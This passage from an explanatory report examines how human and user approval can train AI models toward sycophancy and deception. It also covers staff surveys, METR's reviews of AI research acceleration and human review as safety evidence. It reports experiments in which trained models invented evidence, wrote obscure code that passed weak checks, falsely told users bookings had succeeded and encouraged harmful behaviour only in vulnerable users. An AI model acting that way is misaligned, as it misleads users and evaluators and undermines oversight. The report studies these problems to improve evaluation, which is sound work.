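Human feedback therefore doesn't always teach a model to flatter people, and reward models don't always favour flattery. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the answer the reward model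 scored highest made the model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers to choose from. On the other questions, it made the model less sycophantic. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicted.

The paper also works out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. A developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

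λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

In the Great Wall example, λ is one point, which cancels the reward for agreeing and returns agreement to 30%. In the charming-answers example, λ is 1.76 points under strong training, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. This correction changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping agreement from rising.

Applying the penalty is harder than calculating it. The developer has to know which beliefs are false and have software that detects agreement with them, even when an answer implies it by omission. Training could then produce flattering answers that the software fails to detect. The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy that the model already had. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version on a real model, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy.

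### Sycophancy without ratings

Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on people's approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from before any fine-tuning to final release. Even models trained only to predict text leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor.

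Those models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every fine-tuned version changed its answers more often. Some had been trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences, so ratings can't be the only cause of this behaviour either. The example answers may have included the same behaviour.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made models more sycophantic without using ratings. They rewrote chatbot answers in warmer language without changing their content, then trained five models on them. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on factual and medical questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. They also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers, and the resulting models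 did about as well as the originals or better. A developer who corrected every mistaken rating could therefore still make a model sycophantic by training it to sound warm.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with access to the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

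For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This approximated reviewers' approval, because reviewers in a pilot study usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests.

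| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward model and by 18.3 points for code. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they hadn't become lazier.

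The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but the mistake in the original model's program was much easier to find.

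### The critique and the reply

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same answer, A or B, almost every time and then defend it.

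They then fixed the experiment that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing the original model with a newer one, and requiring the newer model to reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had fallen slightly in the original setup.

When the critics shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on the missing text and also on the older model or its instructions.

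Chandna and colleagues repaired only this one setting, and they didn't ask people to judge the new answers. A model that is right more often could still be more convincing when it is wrong, and they didn't test whether this model was.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said the experiment was meant to imitate weak supervision, and that people in a hurry can't check a long article either. They had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They added that common training software also shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

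This reply is only partly convincing. A hurried person can still look up a quotation, as the freelancers could, but a reward model that isn't given the story can't tell when a quotation is invented. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions.

The experiment still shows that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce answers that fool people who can, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. The evidence from the programming task is stronger. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far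 less often when they were wrong, so optimisation alone doesn't explain the original result.

### Training on a thumbs-up

The critics accept that optimising for users' approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on this, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Chatbots talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the chatbots on these ratings, then repeated the process with more simulated users.

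In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement.

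Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for that, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the users vulnerable. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, which portrayed vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Training produced a model that encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% sensible advice. This result should be expected from maximising approval, because a chatbot gets the most approval by encouraging harmful behaviour only in the users who will reward it for doing so.

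Such a model is hard to detect. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with vulnerable users. A test that included no such users would miss the problem, however large it was. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the temptation scenario, though it improved the models' scores on the public tests. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted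 to visit New York in such weather.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings but not how common they are among real people. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and a company would normally combine users' ratings with other rewards.

The targeting result does identify a particular weakness of user feedback. Users rate the answers to their own messages, and those messages reveal a good deal about them, so a model can learn to use different tricks on different users. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so annotator feedback can teach it only tricks that work on annotators in general.

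### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside a laboratory is the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It added a new reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI wrote in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the rating-based reward gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

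| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Once ratings make up more than half the total reward, training favours the flattering answer, even though the developer still rewards honesty and no user has changed their mind.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only a few testers' unease to weigh against the good results, and it released the new version.

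The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT to a handful for an A/B test, in which users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway. After the release, a user jokingly asked HH about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and HH replied that the idea had potential.

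Users in the A/B test liked a version that drew many complaints within days, and it isn't clear why. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, or users may enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it over a few days. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second explanation. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

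It is also uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who investigated concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But OpenAI does not compare the same update with and without the ratings in either of its accounts, and the new memory features may have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question, without any further training, increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying".

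### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept using feedback from users but promised to give much more weight to their long-term satisfaction, which should catch some of the answers people regret after acting on them. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would block a release over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

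The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating. Experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By the end of November, OpenAI was letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and some of the people who still used it daily protested. They made up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, according to Fortune (2026).

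These later events make it doubtful that approval has lost much of its influence. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted in a reader's online notes, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make a model unsafe.

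One advantage of a personality setting over training on ratings is that users know what they are asking for when they pick "friendly", whereas they may not know when a thumbs-up rewards flattery. OpenAI still can't tell from the choice of setting whether friendlier answers help them more.

### Would other rewards solve the problem?

Developers can evaluate a model's answers without asking people, by running a program's tests, checking a proof by computer, or having an AI grade the answers against written principles. If most training now works this way, mistaken approval may matter much less than the experiments suggest.

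For mathematics and much of programming, this is a good argument, because confident prose doesn't change a proof checker's result. Shapira and colleagues say that if a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check incorrectly, and a correct specification would fix the problem. The repaired reading experiment also supports the argument, because the model became more accurate once the reward model could compare the model's arguments with the story.

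But a check covers only what it tests. The programming reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was a check made up of the two easiest tests for each problem, and the model trained on it wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. A weak check can therefore cause the same problem as a hurried reviewer. A program that passes every test can also be unreadable, or do something its user didn't want.

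AI graders don't get tired like human annotators, but their instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with each of 20 such sets of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

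The models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases with the original instructions, 37.9% with neutral ones and 36.9% with the opposite ones. All 20 comparisons went in the same direction, and the gap grew as training continued. But the gap between the original and opposite instructions was still only three points, and the researchers had chosen values because they were likely to cause trouble. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The study shows that replacing people with an AI grader doesn't guarantee honest answers, but it gives little reason to think AI graders are worse than people.

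An AI grader may also inherit people's mistakes if its training relied on their ratings. Developers usually test a grader by comparing its judgements with people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with their grader, which matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of examples. The comparison is sensible when the researchers know the answer, but otherwise it can miss mistakes they share with the grader.

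Human approval remains hardest to replace where nobody can write a test, such as for advice about a marriage or the tone of a condolence letter. OpenAI's training includes a reward for answers that users like, and that reward is hardest to check in these cases.

Approval can also shape a model without being used in training. When a company develops several versions and releases the one users like best, it selects for approval, much as someone does when using a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Even if OpenAI had left all thumbs-up data out of its April update, the A/B test would still have favoured whichever candidate people most enjoyed talking to.

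## Staff surveys and human review as evidence of safety

AI companies rely on their employees' impressions as well as their customers'. They ask staff how much a model speeds up AI research, and use the answers to help decide what precautions the model needs. If models help build their successors, each new one may arrive sooner than the last, which leaves less time to find out what it can do and fix its faults. Companies' safety policies therefore attach conditions to this kind of acceleration.

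Anthropic has used two such conditions. In early 2026, the condition was that a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". If a model met it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for the speed of progress. Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI.

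If the real speed-up is 1.7 and staff overestimate it by a quarter, the company will believe it has passed 2 and take precautions early, which costs money and delays useful work. If the real figure is 2.4 and staff underestimate it by a quarter, the company will believe it is at 1.8 and carry on as before.

Most of the studies of time savings found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff surveys might therefore err on the side of caution, depending on what the company asks and how it handles the answers.

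### Sixteen employees

In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, none of the 16 employees believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research job, even with near-future improvements to its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). But in the document reporting the survey, Anthropic also wrote that some respondents thought the model already could, given sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

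METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in March and April 2026 and looked at how the company had arrived at "none". Five of the 16 people surveyed had originally given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. A correct summary would have been that 15 people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold and one didn't say.

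METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five worried employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even a polite follow-up can bias a survey if only people who gave a particular answer receive it. Suppose four of the five had misread the question and weren't actually worried, while two of the other 11 had misread it and were. Checking only the five would leave one worried employee out of 16, but checking everyone would leave three.

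METR considered the answer options a bigger problem than the small sample. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was impossible, yet a 45% chance could hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

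The survey's wording may also have nudged employees towards a reassuring answer. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this a minor issue.

METR took calibration more seriously. Developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work, so it doubted that Anthropic's staff could report this accurately, and especially that they could judge the upper limit of a model they had barely used. The trial is only indirect evidence, because estimating time saved on a finished task is different from predicting whether a model could replace a colleague. The developers also overestimated how useful AI was, and the same mistake in this survey would have exaggerated the danger.

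Even if every answer were accurate, the survey could also fail to detect a large increase in the speed of research. AI might do all the coding, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not fully automate anyone's job in the survey's sense, but progress could be far faster. The July threshold covers this case because it concerns speed.

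METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Months of public use are good evidence, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

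### Four times as much output

In an early survey by Anthropic, employees reported a 50% productivity gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the overall claim plausible but adds that the true gain was probably "somewhat lower", partly because METR had found that developers overestimate AI's effect.

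Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says outsiders couldn't tell what the fourfold figure meant. It might mean AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings. It might mean AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is less useful because people have to coordinate. Or it might mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

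The post's author guessed that the real figure in the first sense was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He had little confidence in this guess and no better survey to compare with Anthropic's. His more convincing complaint was that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, even though the model wasn't public and outsiders had hardly any other direct evidence of its effect on research.

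### Speed and value

Last week's work is a poor baseline for measuring how much AI helps, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours on her usual work, at her usual speed, and four hours using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on a dashboard her project hardly needed. If the dashboard is worth as much to the project as six hours of her usual work, her week was worth 42 hours of usual work instead of 40, so AI increased its value by 5%.

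Engineers at Anthropic do some work of this kind, though not all of it is trivial. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The errors did fall, but the four years are a guess about a job that, by Anthropic's account, wouldn't otherwise have been done.

METR tried to separate speed from value in its survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. It measured value by asking how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have had to hire. It also asked about the fraction of their work's value. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. A company that asked only about speed would have reported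 a multiplier roughly 1.5 to 2 times as high.

METR checked the answers against one another and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers contained too many oddities, such as working hours that added up to an impossible total. The remaining answers were broadly consistent, although two of the value questions that should have produced matching answers did not. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considered this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and the employer gets most of the benefit of a more productive employee.

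Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the other five seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth. They may instead have corrected too far, or their work may have suited AI less well. If the trial did influence them, changes in survey results from year to year could partly reflect what respondents had read.

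The sample was also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Still, surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and can include models that only a company's staff have used. METR recommends that AI companies keep running them, but ask about value and survey managers or productivity researchers before individual staff.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

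A fourfold gain for researchers wouldn't make AI improve four times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some progress comes simply from training larger models. Redwood's post offers a rough formula:

overall speed-up = ⅔ × Sᵃ + ⅓

Here S is how many times faster researchers work, and a is how much their speed matters compared with computing power for experiments. The author's best guess for a is 0.55, but he finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to his own guess about S, the March poll, and an informal figure from Anthropic staff. According to Cotra, they were reporting a gain of about twelvefold by November with newer models.

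| Researchers' speed-up | Overall, if a = 0.3 | Overall, if a = 0.55 | Overall, if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (March poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (informal reports) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

A fourfold gain could therefore fall well short of a doubling or slightly exceed it. Even with a perfectly accurate survey, Anthropic couldn't determine whether it had reached its threshold unless it also knew a. Anthropic had written that a doubling would require a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be fortyfold if it was referring to the poll figure. If a is 0.55, the formula gives a required gain of only 5.3-fold.

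Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the productivity gain from the amount of code produced rather than from staff opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output is then multiplied by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. If they used to spend only 30% of their time coding, it is multiplied by about 1.9.

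AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 gives 4.4 times as much code, which would make researchers about twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

This method depends on self-assessment more than it appears to. The model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so that if they produce a lot of code, the code must be worth producing. But they may write code because it is fun or because they wrongly believe it helps. Kwa gives examples from METR of code that people would never have written by hand, including a tool for drawing a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Counting lines of code won't reveal whether people have misjudged what such tools are worth.

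### METR's assessment in November

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention that the conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

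The main public evidence of acceleration was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Test scores don't depend on how productive anyone feels, so they are much better evidence of acceleration than a staff poll.

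METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is weaker evidence about the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a particular answer.

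METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Its private central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's private judgement seems to have been reasonable, but the public lost most of the information in it because the company reported only that the figure was below 2.

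In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, had already concluded from the public version alone that Anthropic was past the threshold.

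She also used the result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Larger training runs supply some of the progress, so if better algorithms have doubled the overall pace of progress, those algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' time and computing power matter equally for finding improvements, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. She raised the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

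That is close to the twelvefold gain staff were reporting. But under Redwood's formula, researchers need to be only 5.3 times as fast for the same doubling, which would mean staff exaggerated more than twofold. Measurements of overall progress can't show which formula is right without better evidence on the value of computing power and how quickly ideas are running out.

People who distrusted high self-reports made mistakes too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A safety team that marked down every staff estimate could take precautions too late.

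### When the safeguard is a reviewer

Anthropic surveys its staff occasionally, but it needs people to review work every day. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and Anthropic says human review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had reached users and caused past incidents on Claude's website. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees also spend time building tools to track what their agents are doing.

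The same pressure affects safety testing. Because staff were short of time, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic considered the risk small for this model but warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If they do, an employee's approval is weak evidence that the tests work.

Some laws nevertheless make a human reviewer one of the main safeguards. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

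Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as lifts.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the flight simulator experiments, explaining the bias to students beforehand reduced their errors of commission but not of omission. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, but for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second crew member made no difference in the flight simulator, but those pairs worked together, and two people who check separately may do better.

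The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide this oversight, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

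Suppose an algorithm wrongly accuses 20 of every 100 people it flags for benefit fraud. A council might not get permission to cut off payments using the algorithm alone, so it promises that a caseworker will review every case, and gets permission. If the caseworker catches four of the 20 mistakes, the other 16 innocent people still lose their benefits, under a system that was approved because of the promised review.

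Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His proposal would be slow and expensive for minor uses, but it puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the system, which can commission a study, instead of on a busy caseworker.

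Human review can be worth keeping even if reviewers miss most errors. In the example, four people keep their benefits because of the caseworker. She can also listen to people whose circumstances the algorithm didn't take into account, and she gives them someone to appeal to. Removing her would make the system worse unless the council used the money saved for a better safeguard.

People can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's expert testers gave the main warning about its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway.

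## Ways to check the benefit without relying on self-assessment

A company can often measure how much AI helps people instead of relying on their own estimates. Where it can't, it can test its reviewers, ask better questions, or give the people who judge AI's work more information.

### Measuring the benefit

The most direct method is a randomised experiment like METR's 2025 trial, but with software that logs how long each task takes and a grader who scores the result without knowing whether AI was used.

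Grading matters because time alone can mislead. Some developers in METR's second trial said that using AI changed the quality of their finished work, for example how many tests they wrote. If AI saves 30 minutes but leaves out tests that someone later spends 40 minutes adding, timing only the original task will show a gain. The grader should not know which work involved AI, because people may mark work down when they know it came from an AI, as participants in one of Cheng's experiments did with advice. She may still recognise an AI's style, so the blinding should be checked by asking her to guess which pieces involved AI. It worked if she is right only half the time.

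The main drawback of randomized trials is that they need many tasks. METR's first trial used 246, and its estimate still had a wide confidence interval. Halving the width would take about four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000. Developers would have done most of this work anyway, but they would have to do half of it without AI, and many now refuse to.

METR has listed several ways around such refusals. One is to run shorter, more intense trials and perhaps pay more. Another is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones where AI would help most, though these tasks may not resemble people's real work. A third is to assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This also stops people from holding back tasks, but it makes keen users of AI even less likely to sign up. It also needs more participants, because a few unusually fast people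 in one group can distort the result.

A company can give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams a month before the rest, so that nobody has to give up a tool they already use. Comparing the two halves during that month measures only how much the new tool adds to the old one, but that is usually what the company needs to know before paying for it.

A company with no comparison group can still score the finished work and log the effort it took. Imai and colleagues subtract effort from quality, measuring both in standard deviations from the average for that task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and half a standard deviation above average in effort scores 0.5. In their better sessions, the AI asked clarifying questions early, while in the worse ones, users spent more effort correcting it. The score can help a company find wasteful ways of working with AI,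 but it can't show whether people would have done better alone.

### Planting errors

An experiment can show that AI helps on average even if the people who review its output miss most of its mistakes. A company can measure how many they miss by planting known errors in that output.

Suppose it plants 20 errors among 200 outputs and a reviewer catches 12. Her detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. More errors would narrow it:

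| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Her result on twenty errors is enough to show that she doesn't catch nine in ten, so a company that relied on her to do that would have to change something. But with so few errors, the company can't tell whether she generally catches more than half, or whether she is worse at catching them than a colleague who caught 15.

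The result also helps estimate how many real errors she missed. Suppose she found six in the other 180 outputs. If she catches 60% of errors, there were probably about ten, so she missed about four. Using the ends of the interval instead gives about two or about nine missed errors, and the true range is wider because six is also a small number. Even this rough estimate is better than her own impression that the AI made only six mistakes.

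A company that tests a reviewer with planted errors must also count how many good outputs she rejects, since she could catch every error by rejecting everything. The planted errors are still needed, because a reviewer who approves everything would look perfect on error-free work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate on those with planted errors than on those without.

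In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used planted errors to test 12 experts who rated teaching videos. The experts first scored ten aspects of each of 12 videos by themselves, and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores had been deliberately changed. On the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, experts disagreed with the AI 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of its correct scores.

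Missing a planted error did limited harm here because the experts had already given their own scores, and they changed only 21% of those scores after seeing a planted error. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first has no earlier judgement to keep.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones in size, because bigger errors are easier to catch. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A company that planted equal numbers of each would measure a detection rate of about 42%. But if nine in ten of the AI's real errors were two-point errors and the rest were four-point errors, the experts would catch about 32% of them.

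Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that nobody could check from the video alone. This was fair to the experts, but it probably made the test easier than real reviewing. One video on cell division showed DNA copying itself at the wrong stage. The AI detected this error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

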